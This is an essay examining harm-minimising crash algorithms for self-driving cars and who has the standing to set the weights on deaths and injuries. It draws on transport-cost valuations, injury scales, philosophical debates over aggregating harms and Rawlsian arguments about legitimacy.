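# Who decides the weights on lives and injuries in utilitarian crash algorithms for self-driving cars

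## What does a harm-minimising car do, and what is the objection to it?

A self-driving car's software steers, brakes and accelerates in place of a human driver. Even very good software cannot prevent every collision, because pedestrians, animals and human drivers behave unpredictably and a moving car needs time to stop. When some harm is unavoidable, the software still determines where the car goes, and so helps determine who gets hurt. The part of the software that does this is the crash algorithm. Engineers may write it as an explicit rule, or it may be implicit in a system that learned to drive from examples.

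One much-discussed proposal for the crash algorithm is harm minimisation, in which the car takes the manoeuvre with the lowest total expected harm to everyone affected. Someone must first supply numbers for how bad each death and injury is. Critics object that these numbers express contested values, which nobody is entitled to set for everyone else.

### One emergency, in numbers

In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016), the transport researcher Noah Goodall describes a car approaching a tunnel when a child runs into the road from behind a rock. The car brakes but cannot slow down enough. Staying in its lane will probably kill the child, while swerving into the tunnel entrance will kill the car's occupant. Goodall adds that a real car would have options in between, such as swerving as far as it can without touching the wall, which might let the child survive by moving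 just far enough.

A real car would also have only estimates to work with. The first two columns below show invented values for the software's estimate of each person's chance of dying. The example leaves out non-fatal injuries.

| Manoeuvre | Child's chance of dying | Occupant's chance of dying | Total, equal weights | Total, occupant counts double | Total, occupant counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
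| Stay in lane | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Swerve part-way | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Swerve fully | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

If both lives count equally, the full swerve has the lowest total harm. If the occupant counts double, the partial swerve does. If the occupant counts triple, the car stays in its lane and most likely kills the child. Only the weight on the occupant differs between these cases, since the sensors, brakes and estimates are the same in all three.

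In general, let $A$ be the set of manoeuvres open to the car, and let $i$ run over the $n$ people whom any of them might hurt. Harm minimisation then picks

$$a^{*}=\arg\min_{a\in A}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,p_i(a)\,h_i(a)$$

Here $p_i(a)$ is the probability that person $i$ is harmed if the car does $a$, and $h_i(a)$ is how bad that harm would be, which a designer might rate on a medical injury scale. The weight $w_i$ sets how much harm to that person counts in the total. If a manoeuvre could injure the same person in several ways, each possible injury gets its own term. Analysts call the product of probability and harm "risk". A formula like this one is a welfare function, meaning that it combines the harms and benefits to everyone affected into a single number for ranking options.

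The same arithmetic can govern ordinary driving. Goodall reproduces an example from a Google patent in which a car stuck behind a truck could change lanes to get a better view of the traffic light. The patent gives each bad event a magnitude and a probability. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, while losing the information from a camera has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10%. Multiplying magnitude by probability gives each a penalty of 1, so the two risks count equally. Goodall cautions that the magnitudes are only examples and may not match those a working system would use.

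### Why utilitarianism points to this rule

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall, with everyone's well-being counting equally. In a crash, most of the well-being at stake depends on deaths and injuries, so doing the most good means causing the least harm. The calculation uses probabilities because nobody knows the outcome beforehand, and it adds the harms to different people together because everyone counts equally.

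In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, the philosopher Patrick Lin (2016) imagines a car with one passenger on a narrow cliff road when a school bus carrying 28 children comes round the corner, partly in the car's lane. A collision would endanger 30 people, including the bus driver and the passenger. If each has a one in three chance of dying, the expected toll is ten deaths. Driving off the cliff would certainly kill the passenger but no one else, so the harm-minimising car drives off the cliff. Lin then replaces the bus with a car carrying five people and lowers the chance of death to one in ten. The expected toll of a collision is now 0.6 deaths, which is less than one, so the car stays on the road.

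The rule also has practical advantages. Goodall points out that it always yields some action, whereas a list of prohibitions can leave a car with no permitted move. A car programmed with a list of priorities, such as avoiding pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third, might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing another vehicle when braking would have led to a much milder crash. An explicit sum also lets investigators trace why the car acted as it did in a crash.

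A utilitarian need not want the rule in every car, though. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, notes that people might be afraid to ride in cars that could sacrifice them. If self-driving cars are safer overall, a utilitarian might then favour cars that protect their passengers, because more people would use them and fewer people would die in total. So utilitarianism leads straightforwardly to harm minimisation only if the choice of rule does not affect how many people use the cars.

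Cases like these descend from the trolley problem, a thought experiment that Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later elaborated. A runaway tram is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one. Many people think it permissible to pull the switch but wrong to push a heavy man into the tram's path to save the five, and philosophers still argue over what explains the difference. The trolley problem is of limited help in designing cars. It offers only two options, whose outcomes are certain, and Nyholm observes that it leaves out the questions of moral and legal responsibility that are central in traffic.

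### Deciding in advance

A human driver in front of the tunnel would have a second or two to react and would act on instinct. Lin thinks a prosecution is unlikely even if the driver reacts badly and kills someone, since the reaction is forced and involves no forethought or malice. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) stresses that an automated car's response comes from logic that programmers wrote months or years earlier. Lin infers that programmers cannot plead panic, and that a court might call a death premeditated homicide if they foresaw that their cost function would cause it, or gross negligence if they did not. Lin also told Fortune (2016) that the law here was untested.

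Goodall (2016), in *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?*, imagines a trial over a 2034 crash in which a driverless car kills a drunken man who falls in front of it. The family's lawyer asks the lead software designer why the car didn't swerve across the double yellow line and hit an empty vehicle instead. Courts don't ask human drivers that question, but the designer will need an answer because they had years to think about it.

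A choice programmed in advance is also repeated in every car that runs the program. Another Google patent describes a car that shifts sideways in its lane, away from a large truck and towards a small car, to reduce its overall risk. Goodall remarks that this would hardly matter as one driver's habit, but if all driverless cars did it, people in small cars would face extra risk they had never consented to.

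### The objection

The formula needs value judgements. Measurements cannot settle how many broken legs are as bad as one death, or whether a passenger should count for less than a pedestrian because the passenger brought the car onto the road. Reasonable people disagree about such things even after hearing each other out, which the political philosopher John Rawls called reasonable pluralism. But the software must contain some answer, so a manufacturer or regulator picks one, and the cars apply it to everyone on the road, including the people who reject it.

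The alleged fault can be called value dogmatism, which means building one contested set of value judgements into a welfare function and applying it to everyone as if it were settled. This is only a convenient label, and participants in the debate express the objection in terms of pluralism, legitimacy and paternalism.

The charge does not depend on the numbers being wrong. Someone who thinks equal weights exactly right can still hold that an engineering team has no standing to lay them down for people who think otherwise. That sets it apart from some other complaints about harm minimisation:

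- **Rights.** Adding up harms may be the wrong method whatever the weights, because it allows benefits to several people to justify killing one; Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, calls its failure to recognise individual rights the main obstacle for utilitarianism.
- **Buyers.** The rule may fail in the market, since in surveys by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, which Nyholm discusses, people wanted other people's cars to minimise harm but preferred for themselves a car that would save them.
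- **Groups.** The rule may load harm onto particular kinds of people, as when a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists picks the one with the helmet, who is likelier to survive, and so penalises the careful rider.

A designer could answer every one of these and still face the charge of dogmatism from someone who never accepted the formula.

### Goodall and Lin, 2014 to 2016

The parts of the objection were in print early, though neither Goodall nor Lin put them together in quite this form. Nyholm dates the first papers on the subject in philosophy and ethics journals to 2014. That year Goodall's article on decision making during crashes, in a transport research journal, considered a car on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can go off the bridge or hit the bus head-on. It can also try to squeeze past on the right, which avoids a crash if the bus corrects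 its course and otherwise produces a collision more dangerous than the head-on one. To compare these, Goodall proposed what the article calls a primitive objective function:

$$f(X)=\sum_{x\in X}s(x)\,\mathbf{P}(x\mid X)$$

$X$ is the set of possible outcomes of one trajectory, $\mathbf{P}$ is the probability of each outcome given that trajectory, and $s$ is the severity of each outcome. The function $s$ replaces both the weight and the harm in the earlier formula. Goodall thought the options, outcomes and probabilities were the hardest part technically, and severity was the hardest part morally.

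In the same article, Goodall warns that somebody would have to decide "with absolute moral authority" what is right in every situation on the road, and notes that two thousand years of moral inquiry have produced no consensus. Goodall is criticising systems of fixed rules, such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, although the warning sounds very much like the charge of dogmatism. As a first phase, Goodall recommends a system that minimises global damage, with standards that developers, lawyers, transport engineers and ethicists would agree on and keep open to inspection. This openness would expose a manufacturer that secretly favoured its own customers, but it would do less for a pedestrian who rejects the standards the experts agreed on.

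Robohub's *Reader poll* (2014) summarises an article from that spring, "The Robot Car of Tomorrow May Just Be Programmed to Hit You", in which Lin argued that designing crash algorithms is a matter of ethics, however rarely a car might need one. Stanford CIS's *You or the pedestrian* quotes Lin from the same year comparing such algorithms to the targeting software of military weapons. In the 2016 chapter, Lin argues that science and engineering cannot discover the weights, so people have to stipulate them and should ideally agree on them. The passenger on the cliff road, however, may value their own life above the 29 others, or may reject consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. Lin is most troubled in that case that the machine makes the sacrifice without the passenger's consent or even foreknowledge.

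The chapter's remedies are mild by comparison. Lin asks industry to discuss its choices with the wider community and explain them beforehand. Lin also opposed leaving the decision to owners, and attacked adjustable ethics settings in *Here's a Terrible Idea*. *Will My Next Car Be a Libertarian or a Utilitarian?* (Fournier, June 2016) raised the question of authority in its subtitle, "Who Will Decide?"

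### What cars contain in 2026

Software that explicitly minimises everyone's risk is easiest to find in research. A trajectory planner assigns a penalty to each possible path for the next few seconds and picks the path with the lowest penalty. Researchers can include risk to other people in that penalty. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) presents a planner that can minimise risk from the perspective of different road users, or their collective risk.

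Tesla's cars instead use a single neural network that turns camera video and a few other inputs into steering and acceleration, as Elluswamy (2026) describes in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*. Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI team, gives the example of a car that must either drive through a puddle or move into the oncoming lane, a "tiny trolley problem" that separate hand-written rules handle badly. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports Elluswamy's view that the network learns human values from recordings of human driving. Engineers don't enter a table of weights in such a system, but the car's driving may still reflect implicit weights.

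Waymo also builds on a large learned model (*Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving*, 2025), but it rejects a pure end-to-end design. Waymo (2026) describes a separate safety system that monitors every trajectory the main system proposes. That safety system must apply some standard of acceptable risk. This is different from adding up weighted injuries, and Waymo's description does not say the system does that.

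Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) reports that David Twohig, who has worked for Waymo, calls the dilemma a myth because a self-driving car should in theory never reach a point where it cannot prevent an accident. But cars on the road do reach that point. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) describes a crash in which a pedestrian came out from behind a stopped vehicle and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting them. The pedestrian got up and walked to the sidewalk. Waymo's account mentions hard braking but no weighing of one victim against another.

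In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman gives a different reason to doubt that the crash was unavoidable. It happened near an elementary school at drop-off time, and he argues that the presence of children called for extra caution before anyone stepped out. If so, the decision that mattered was how fast to drive past the school. That decision trades a child's safety against a passenger's time on every such trip, whether or not an emergency follows.

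## Where in the calculation do value judgements enter?

To find the best speed past a school by adding up harms, engineers need to know how often children run into the road there, how quickly the car can stop and how badly a child is hurt at each impact speed. Those are questions of fact, even where the answers are uncertain. Someone must also decide how much of a passenger's time a given reduction in a child's risk is worth. That is a question of value, and better data will not settle it. Both kinds of question arise throughout the calculation, and a single number often depends on both.

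### Who counts, and which harms count

The formula sums over everyone a manoeuvre might hurt. Sensors can detect who is within reach, but the designer has to decide whether they all belong in the sum. A typical sum includes the occupants and the other people on the road, but leaves out animals. Many utilitarians, from Jeremy Bentham onwards, would object because they think an animal's suffering counts too. The typical sum also leaves out the victims' families, although a death usually harms them badly.

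Value judgements also enter in deciding what counts as harm. Goodall suggests that people widely agree that injury is preferable to death and property damage is preferable to injury. A car that followed this ranking strictly would wreck a row of parked vehicles to spare one person a bruise. A designer can avoid this by adding property damage and harm to people into a single total, but must then put a price on the risk of death.

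US transport officials already put a price on preventing a death. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) defines the value of a statistical life as what people would pay for safety improvements that together prevent one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their yearly chance of dying by one in 10,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value is $10 million. The department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version effective since March 2026, gives the current figure as $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. At that price, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing somebody counts as a cost of $14,200. A car that minimised total cost would take that chance to avoid doing $20,000 of damage to an empty parked car.

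The Department based its figure on nine studies of how much extra employers pay workers to take riskier jobs. The average was $9.14 million in 2012 dollars, which the Department has since adjusted for prices and incomes. It left out two studies whose estimates, $21.65 million and $36.17 million, it considered implausibly high. How much extra those workers earn is a factual question, although a hard one, since they may misjudge the risks. A value judgement enters in deciding whether their bargains should set the price of a pedestrian's life.

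Using one monetary value for every death is also a moral decision, because it overrides measured differences in willingness to pay. Richer people will pay more for safety, so a designer who relied only on those measurements would count a rich person's death as worse than a poor person's. The US Department of Transportation instead assigns every death the same value "regardless of the age, income, or other distinct characteristics" of those affected. Few people would object to ignoring income.

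This figure may also be unreliable in a car because the method behind it assumes that people would pay twice as much to avoid twice the risk. The Department warns that this assumption fails for large risks, when the payment would take up a substantial part of someone's income. Most of its regulations deal with risks like one in 10,000 a year, whereas the options open to a car about to crash may carry a 40% or an 80% chance of killing someone.

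### How bad is an injury compared with a death?

If every harm in the sum is a death or an injury, only the ratios between their weights matter, not the dollar price. Doctors grade crash injuries on the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale (MAIS), which gives each person the grade of their worst injury, from 1 for minor to 6 for unsurvivable. The grades rank injuries by threat to life, but the steps between them are not equal, so nobody can use the grades alone to work out how many grade 4 injuries are as bad as a death.

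The US Department of Transportation (2011) explained that research could not produce a credible willingness-to-pay figure for every possible injury. It therefore expresses each injury as a fraction of a death, using the share of remaining quality-adjusted life years that a typical victim loses. A year in perfect health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0, so a year in health rated 0.6 counts as 0.6.

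The fractions come from *Uncertainty Analysis of Quality Adjusted Life Years Lost* (Spicer and Miller, 2010), which updated an index from the 1980s. For the original index, four physicians rated how far each type of injury typically reduces a person's mobility, thinking, daily activities and senses, how much pain and disfigurement it causes, and how long each effect lasts. Later researchers added work-disability data on 452,000 people injured at work. Spicer and Miller then converted these losses into a single number using weights from published surveys, and averaged the results over people injured in American crashes between 2000 and 2006.

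The doctors' ratings are estimates of fact, which researchers could check against patients' records. The survey weights express how bad people think it is to lose a given ability. One survey method asks respondents what risk of death they would accept to be rid of a condition, while another asks how many years of life they would give up. In the studies Spicer and Miller collected, the value of a year of blindness ranged from 0.47 to 0.63 of a healthy year. For the worst cognitive impairment, some values were below zero, meaning worse than death. Spicer and Miller used the median of the studies' values.

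The Department's weights have not changed since. *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), from FMCSA, the US regulator of trucks and buses, uses the same ones. Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023) published a newer scale in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, a report for the federal road safety agency NHTSA. They adjusted the old ratings for hospital patients to match the disability that researchers had observed in patients in several countries.

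| Worst injury | Department's weight | Value at $14.2 million per death | Weight in Blincoe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIS 1, minor | 0.003 | $42,600 | 0.0043 |
| MAIS 2, moderate | 0.047 | $667,400 | 0.0417 |
| MAIS 3, serious | 0.105 | $1,491,000 | 0.1828 |
| MAIS 4, severe | 0.266 | $3,777,200 | 0.3044 |
| MAIS 5, critical | 0.593 | $8,420,600 | 0.5252 |
| MAIS 6 or death | 1.000 | $14,200,000 | 1.0000 |

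In a few cases the newer calculation put the loss from an injury above the loss of a whole remaining life. Blincoe and colleagues acknowledged that some people might fear severe, lasting impairment more than death, but they did not think their method could support that judgement, so they capped every injury at the value of a death. Without the cap, a crash algorithm could rate killing a person as better than injuring them.

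### One death or three severe injuries

Suppose one manoeuvre will kill one person and the only alternative will give three people MAIS 4 injuries. On the Department's weights, the injuries add up to 3 × 0.266 = 0.798, which is less than the weight of 1 for a death, so the car injures the three people.

Another designer might count every injury of MAIS 3 or worse as one casualty, the same as a death. Road safety statisticians do something close to this when they count people "killed or seriously injured". Trajectory planners, including one that researchers in Munich built, need some scale of this kind. The three injuries now add up to 3 and the death still counts as 1, so the car kills the one person. Both designers have the same estimates of what each manoeuvre will do and disagree only about how bad a severe injury is. The car's choice changes when the weight of a severe injury passes one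 third of the weight of a death.

A designer could reverse the decision using only published evidence, because estimates of the weight of a MAIS 4 injury fall on both sides of one third of a death. The Department's 26.6% is the median from a set of studies. When Spicer and Miller repeated their calculation with survey weights from the pessimistic end of the middle half of those studies, a MAIS 4 injury came to 33.8% of a death, and three of them to 1.014 deaths.

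The two American scales also disagree with each other about some trades:

| Harm to compare with one death | Department's weights | Blincoe and colleagues | Each MAIS 3+ injury counts as a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three MAIS 4 injuries | 0.798 | 0.913 | 3 |
| Six MAIS 3 injuries | 0.630 | 1.097 | 6 |
| 334 MAIS 1 injuries | 1.002 | 1.436 | 0 |

A car with the Department's weights would cause six serious injuries to save a life, while a car with the newer weights would let the person die. Part of this disagreement is factual, because the newer scale relies on evidence about how patients recovered. Better data might resolve that part, but someone would still have to judge how much a lost ability matters and whether medical bills and lost earnings belong in the total. Blincoe and colleagues also publish figures that include such costs, at about $3.61 million for a severe (MAIS 4) injury and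 $11.26 million for a death, so three severe injuries come to 96% of a death.

None of these numbers was meant for a car's crash decisions. The Department uses its weights to compare the costs and benefits of regulations that affect large and mostly anonymous populations, and it tells officials not to treat its values as a line between justified and unjustified actions. A car that chooses an option because it scores 0.798 and the alternative scores 1 uses the values to draw that line.

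### Age and remaining years

The Department bases its weights on years of life, yet it values every death equally. It can do both only because the weights are averages. The people in Spicer and Miller's crash data had an average of 46.8 years left to live, and a MAIS 4 injury meant a loss of 11.9 quality-adjusted years, or about a quarter of that.

A designer who counted the years directly would sometimes get the opposite answer. Suppose the first manoeuvre would kill an old person with ten years left to live. Three average MAIS 4 injuries take away 35.8 quality-adjusted years and the death takes away at most ten, so by this count the car should kill the old person, whereas on the Department's weights it should injure the three.

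Age can also enter through the probabilities. Goodall quotes the safety researcher Leonard Evans, who found that if two drivers aged 20 and 70 are in the same crash, the older is three times as likely to die. Suppose a car must hit one of two similar vehicles, one driven by a 20-year-old and the other by a 70-year-old. It will hit the 20-year-old's if it minimises expected deaths. If it minimises expected years of life lost, it will probably hit the 70-year-old's, because the younger driver has perhaps 60 years to lose and the older perhaps 15. Multiplying the older driver's 15 years by three to account for the higher risk gives 45, which is still less than 60.

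How long people of a given age tend to live is a fact, but whether a death is worse when it takes more years of life is a moral question. Some people think a young person's death is worse because the young have more at stake or have not yet had their fair share of life. Others hold that each person has only one life to lose and that an old person's claim to keep it is as strong as anyone's.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance in 2024 that valued children's lives at double the adult rate, then withdrew it in February 2026 over legal and fairness problems, according to PolicyRisk (2026). The US Department of Transportation does not adjust its values for infants, disabled passengers or the elderly, but it asks analysts to tell decision-makers when a measure particularly affects them. Decision-makers can then use their judgement on a new regulation, but a self-driving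 car has no such human review in the last second before a crash.

### Fault and helmets

Suppose two people step into the road against a red light, and the car can spare them only by hitting one person on the pavement. If everyone counts equally, the car hits the person on the pavement. If people who break the rules count half as much, the two options tie, and if they count for less than half, the car hits the two in the road.

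Some people think that those who create a danger should bear more of it, especially if the alternative is to shift it onto someone who did nothing wrong. Others reply that carelessness is a poor reason for letting someone die, and that a small child who runs into the road is hardly at fault. Software could determine who had the right of way, at least in simple cases, but how much that should matter is a value judgement. Weighting everyone equally is also a value judgement, because it treats fault as irrelevant.

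Protective equipment raises a similar problem, but it enters the formula through the probability of death. In Goodall's case of the two motorcyclists, suppose the rider with the helmet has a 0.20 chance of dying if hit and the rider without one 0.30 (the numbers are invented). Both riders have a weight of 1, and nobody has programmed the car to penalise helmet use. The car still hits the helmeted rider, because that rider has the smaller product of probability and harm.

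Goodall notes that the same reasoning would lead a car to hit whichever of two vehicles had the better safety rating, so people who had paid for more protection would become targets. In the same crash, a woman is 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age, and a drunk driver is twice as likely to die as a sober one. A car that used these figures and could judge who was in the other vehicles would aim for men and sober drivers. Laws and guidelines in some countries forbid software to weigh personal features like sex and age, but wearing a helmet may not count as one.

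A designer who finds this unfair can make the car ignore helmets. It would then choose between the riders at random, and expected deaths would rise from 0.20 to 0.25. The designer can also raise the helmeted rider's weight. At a weight of 1.5 the two options tie, and above that the car hits the rider without a helmet. How well helmets work is a factual question, but choosing among these three designs requires a value judgement about what the careful rider is owed.

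Utilitarians can answer that targeting riders who wear helmets might discourage helmet use and so cause more deaths overall. I doubt this effect would be large, since few riders would ever be in such a crash or think about it when deciding whether to wear a helmet.

 The complaint about unfairness would remain even if nobody changed their habits.

### May harms to different people be added together?

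On the Department's weights, a minor injury counts as 0.003 of a death, so it takes 334 minor injuries to outweigh one death. A car that could either kill one person or give 334 people minor injuries should therefore kill the one person. No car is likely to face that choice, but the same weight applies to ordinary driving decisions, such as how hard to brake. It makes a minor injury that is sure to happen to a passenger as bad as a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian.

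Someone who dislikes this result could lower the weight of a minor injury. It would then take more minor injuries to outweigh a death, but enough of them still would as long as the weight is above zero. The underlying dispute is over whether harms to different people add up in this way at all.

In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), the philosopher John Taurek denied that harms to different people can be added together. He imagines a supply of a drug that can save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. Each person would lose only their own life, so he doesn't see the five deaths as a larger harm than the one. He would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance. A car built on this view would choose at random between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, which most people find very hard to accept.

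T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), defends saving the greater number without adding up harms across people. He tests a moral principle by the objections that individuals could raise to it, one at a time. Suppose a rescuer who can save either one person or two tosses a coin. The second member of the pair can object that their life made no difference, because the rescuer would also have tossed a coin with one person on each side. The rescuer can meet that objection only by letting the extra person break the tie. So when each person faces the same harm, Scanlon's view and harm minimisation lead to the same manoeuvre.

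A utilitarian calculation and Scanlon's view can give different answers when the harms are very unequal. In Scanlon's best-known example, an accident in a television station leaves a technician, Jones, in severe pain, and the only way to help him at once is to interrupt a World Cup match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks we should help Jones however many viewers there are, because no single viewer has a complaint remotely as serious. By the same reasoning, preventing bruises could not justify causing a death, however many people would otherwise be bruised.

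Three severe injuries are a harder case, since losing the use of one's legs is much more serious than missing a football match. Partial aggregation is the view that lesser harms can together outweigh a greater one, but only if each is serious enough by comparison. Alex Voorhoeve, in "How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?" (2014), suggests that a lesser harm is serious enough if a person could permissibly avoid it for themselves instead of saving a stranger from the greater one. By this test, MAIS 4 injuries may well count against a death, while minor injuries surely don't. If so, the car would add up the severe injuries and ignore the 334 minor ones.

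This matches many people's intuitions, but it can produce a circular ranking when harms are compared in small steps. On the Department's weights, four MAIS 4 injuries are worse than a death, twelve MAIS 3 injuries are worse than those four, 36 MAIS 2 injuries are worse than those twelve, and 576 minor injuries are worse than those 36. A defender of partial aggregation who accepts every step must still say that the death is worse than the 576 minor injuries, which makes the ranking circular. A planner that gives each option a single number and picks the lowest cannot represent such a ranking. The defender can reject one of the steps, but then has to explain why harms so close in severity cannot be added together.

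Alastair Norcross, in "Comparing Harms" (1997), gives another argument for adding everything. Lower speed limits would save lives, but most people oppose them because they are inconvenient. If small benefits to millions can justify some deaths there, it is hard to see why they never could elsewhere. One reply is that each driver accepts a tiny risk in exchange for a personal benefit, which is different from picking out one person to die. A crash algorithm has features of both cases, because engineers set its rule before anyone knows who the victims will be, but the car applies it to particular people in front of it.

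Others object to reducing outcomes to a single number. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023), Kolker, Dennis and colleagues take up the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's complaint that outcomes often have no common measure. A holiday in Hawaii is better than an apple, but nobody can say how many apples it is worth, and a thousand apples may be no more tempting than a hundred. Their software sorts outcomes into ranked classes, and nothing in a lower class can outweigh anything in a higher one. They tested it on an imaginary automated library.

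A designer could rank death in the top class and minor injuries in a lower one, so that 334 minor injuries would never outweigh one death. But if the car also uses expected values, the smallest increase in the chance of a death would outweigh any number of certain injuries. Since every journey carries some chance of killing someone, such a car might never drive at all. The designer could ignore risks of death below some threshold, but would then have to justify the choice of threshold.

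### One published algorithm

Real proposals make most of these judgements in a few lines. Pickering and Burnham (2022), in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, simulate a car that can either hit a rigid barrier, which endangers its occupants, or steer into pedestrians. For the occupants, the software predicts how far the front of the car will crumple. For the pedestrians, it predicts the speed of impact. It places each prediction on a scale of severity from 1 to 5 and converts the result into a cost:

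$$C = N\left[\,u_l\,(n_l!)^2 + u_h\,(n_h!)^2\,\right]$$

$N$ is the number of people on that side. The predicted severity usually falls between two neighbouring levels, $n_l$ and $n_h$, and the shares $u_l$ and $u_h$ show how close it is to each. Squaring the factorials gives the five levels costs of 1, 4, 36, 576 and 14,400. The car takes the path with the lower cost.

In Pickering and Burnham's main example, a car with two occupants is travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) and has ten metres to brake, so it will still be moving at 17.32 m/s on impact. At that speed, a pedestrian's injury falls between levels 3 and 4, with a share of 0.3745 at level 4. The harm score is therefore 0.6255 × 36 + 0.3745 × 576 = 238.2 for each pedestrian and 476.4 for two. Pickering and Burnham give 390.2 for the two occupants and conclude that the car should hit the barrier.

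That second figure looks like a slip. The paper's calculation puts the occupants' share at level 4 at 0.7054, so the formula gives 0.2946 × 36 + 0.7054 × 576 = 416.9 for each occupant, or about 834 for two. One gets the published figure only by swapping the two shares. With the correct figure, the car steers into the two pedestrians. The results at 16 m/s, which do not contain the slip, lead to the same choice, with 26.8 for two pedestrians against 38.0 for two occupants.

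The arithmetic is a factual error that anyone can put right. The formula also fixes these values, which no check of the arithmetic would reveal:

- Everyone counts equally, and a pedestrian's age affects neither their weight nor the estimate of their injuries.
- Only physical injuries count, so fault and damage to property make no difference.
- One person at level 5 counts for as much as 25 people at level 4, 400 at level 3 or 14,400 at level 1.
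- Harms add up without limit, because the cost rises in proportion to the number of people.
- Steering into someone is no worse than staying on course and hitting them.
- A given depth of crumpling is as bad for an occupant as a given speed of impact is for a pedestrian.

Pickering and Burnham set out to value everyone equally, but the way they match the scales for occupants and pedestrians favours the occupants. At level 3 on both scales, the front of the car has crumpled by about 0.58 metres and a pedestrian is hit at about 15.6 m/s, or 56 km/h. They regard crumpling of up to 0.59 metres as low risk because the passenger compartment stays intact. But in the British crash data they reproduce, every pedestrian hit at between 50 and 60 km/h suffered severe or fatal injuries. The formula therefore treats a fairly low risk to an occupant as equally bad as the near certainty that a pedestrian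 will be badly hurt. Better injury data could correct the match, but someone would first have to decide which injuries to treat as equally bad.

The steep rise in weights across the five injury levels also affects the car's choice. Pickering and Burnham chose it to make the car try hard to avoid the worst injuries, which is a reasonable aim but not the only one. In the same crash at 20 m/s, but with three pedestrians instead of two, the corrected figure gives a weighted harm of 715 for the pedestrians and 834 for the two occupants, so the car hits the pedestrians. If the five levels were weighted 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the totals would be 10.1 for the pedestrians and 7.4 for the occupants, and the car would hit the barrier.

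## Why would it be wrong to settle these judgements for everyone?

Someone has to choose the weights, because a planner that adds up harms cannot run without them. Pickering and Burnham at least gave a reason for their steep scale. A critic who calls such a choice dogmatic has to explain why making it would be wrong even if the weights were chosen well. Critics have offered two main explanations. The first is that crash rules bind everyone on the road, so they need a justification that people with different moral views can accept. The second is that the decision belongs to the person whose life is at stake, and a designer who fixes the answer takes that decision away from them.

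### The argument from legitimacy

1. Crash rules are coercive public rules. They settle which risks people must bear, and nobody who uses the road can opt out.
2. A coercive public rule that affects people's basic rights is legitimate only if it is justifiable to people with different reasonable moral views.
3. A utilitarian formula, with its weights, is justifiable only from within one such view.
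4. So it is illegitimate to impose a utilitarian formula on everyone.

Crash rules are coercive because pedestrians never agree to the software in a passing car, but a government that licenses the car requires them to put up with it. Brändle and Schmidt (2021), who apply John Rawls's political philosophy to self-driving cars, argue that a liberal democracy has to be involved because the cars put people's lives and bodily integrity at risk and the state must protect both. It is less clear that the rules are coercive if a manufacturer picks the formula and no law requires it. But the state still lets the cars onto public roads, and a company has even less standing than a parliament to decide who should bear the danger.

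The demand for justification comes from Rawls. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that we should expect lasting moral disagreement when people are free to think for themselves. The considerations are complicated, and people who have led different lives weigh them differently, so two people can disagree without either being selfish or misinformed. Rawls calls this reasonable pluralism, and *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* describes it as a basic feature of democracy. But someone who wants to force a religion on others, or who denies them equal standing, is not reasonable in Rawls's sense.

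His answer to this disagreement is public reason, which requires people to justify basic political rules by considerations that all reasonable citizens can accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* gives freedom and equality as examples. Under this standard, a utilitarian legislator should not rest the case for a law on the claim that only total well-being matters, just as a Catholic legislator should not rest it on papal teaching alone.

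Brändle and Schmidt offer two reasons for accepting this standard. The first is stability. If a rule is only a truce between rival groups, whichever group grows stronger will try to change it, but people have their own reasons to keep a rule that fits their sense of justice. The second is political autonomy, since citizens govern themselves only if they could see the rules as ones they would have chosen on reflection.

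The remaining premise concerns utilitarianism, which other people might reject. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) describes a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can brake, in which case the motorcyclist will kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but saving the crowd. Harm minimisation requires the car to accelerate. But many people think killing someone is worse than failing to prevent deaths, and they would let the car brake. They can understand the utilitarian's calculation and still find no reason in it to give up their view.

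The word "only" in that premise matters because a rule that utilitarians like may also be acceptable to people with other views, for their own reasons. A Kantian and a utilitarian can both support a ban on drunk driving. To reach the conclusion, the critic must show that nobody outside utilitarianism has sufficient reason to accept the formula, which is much harder to show for some parts of it than for others.

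### Left turns

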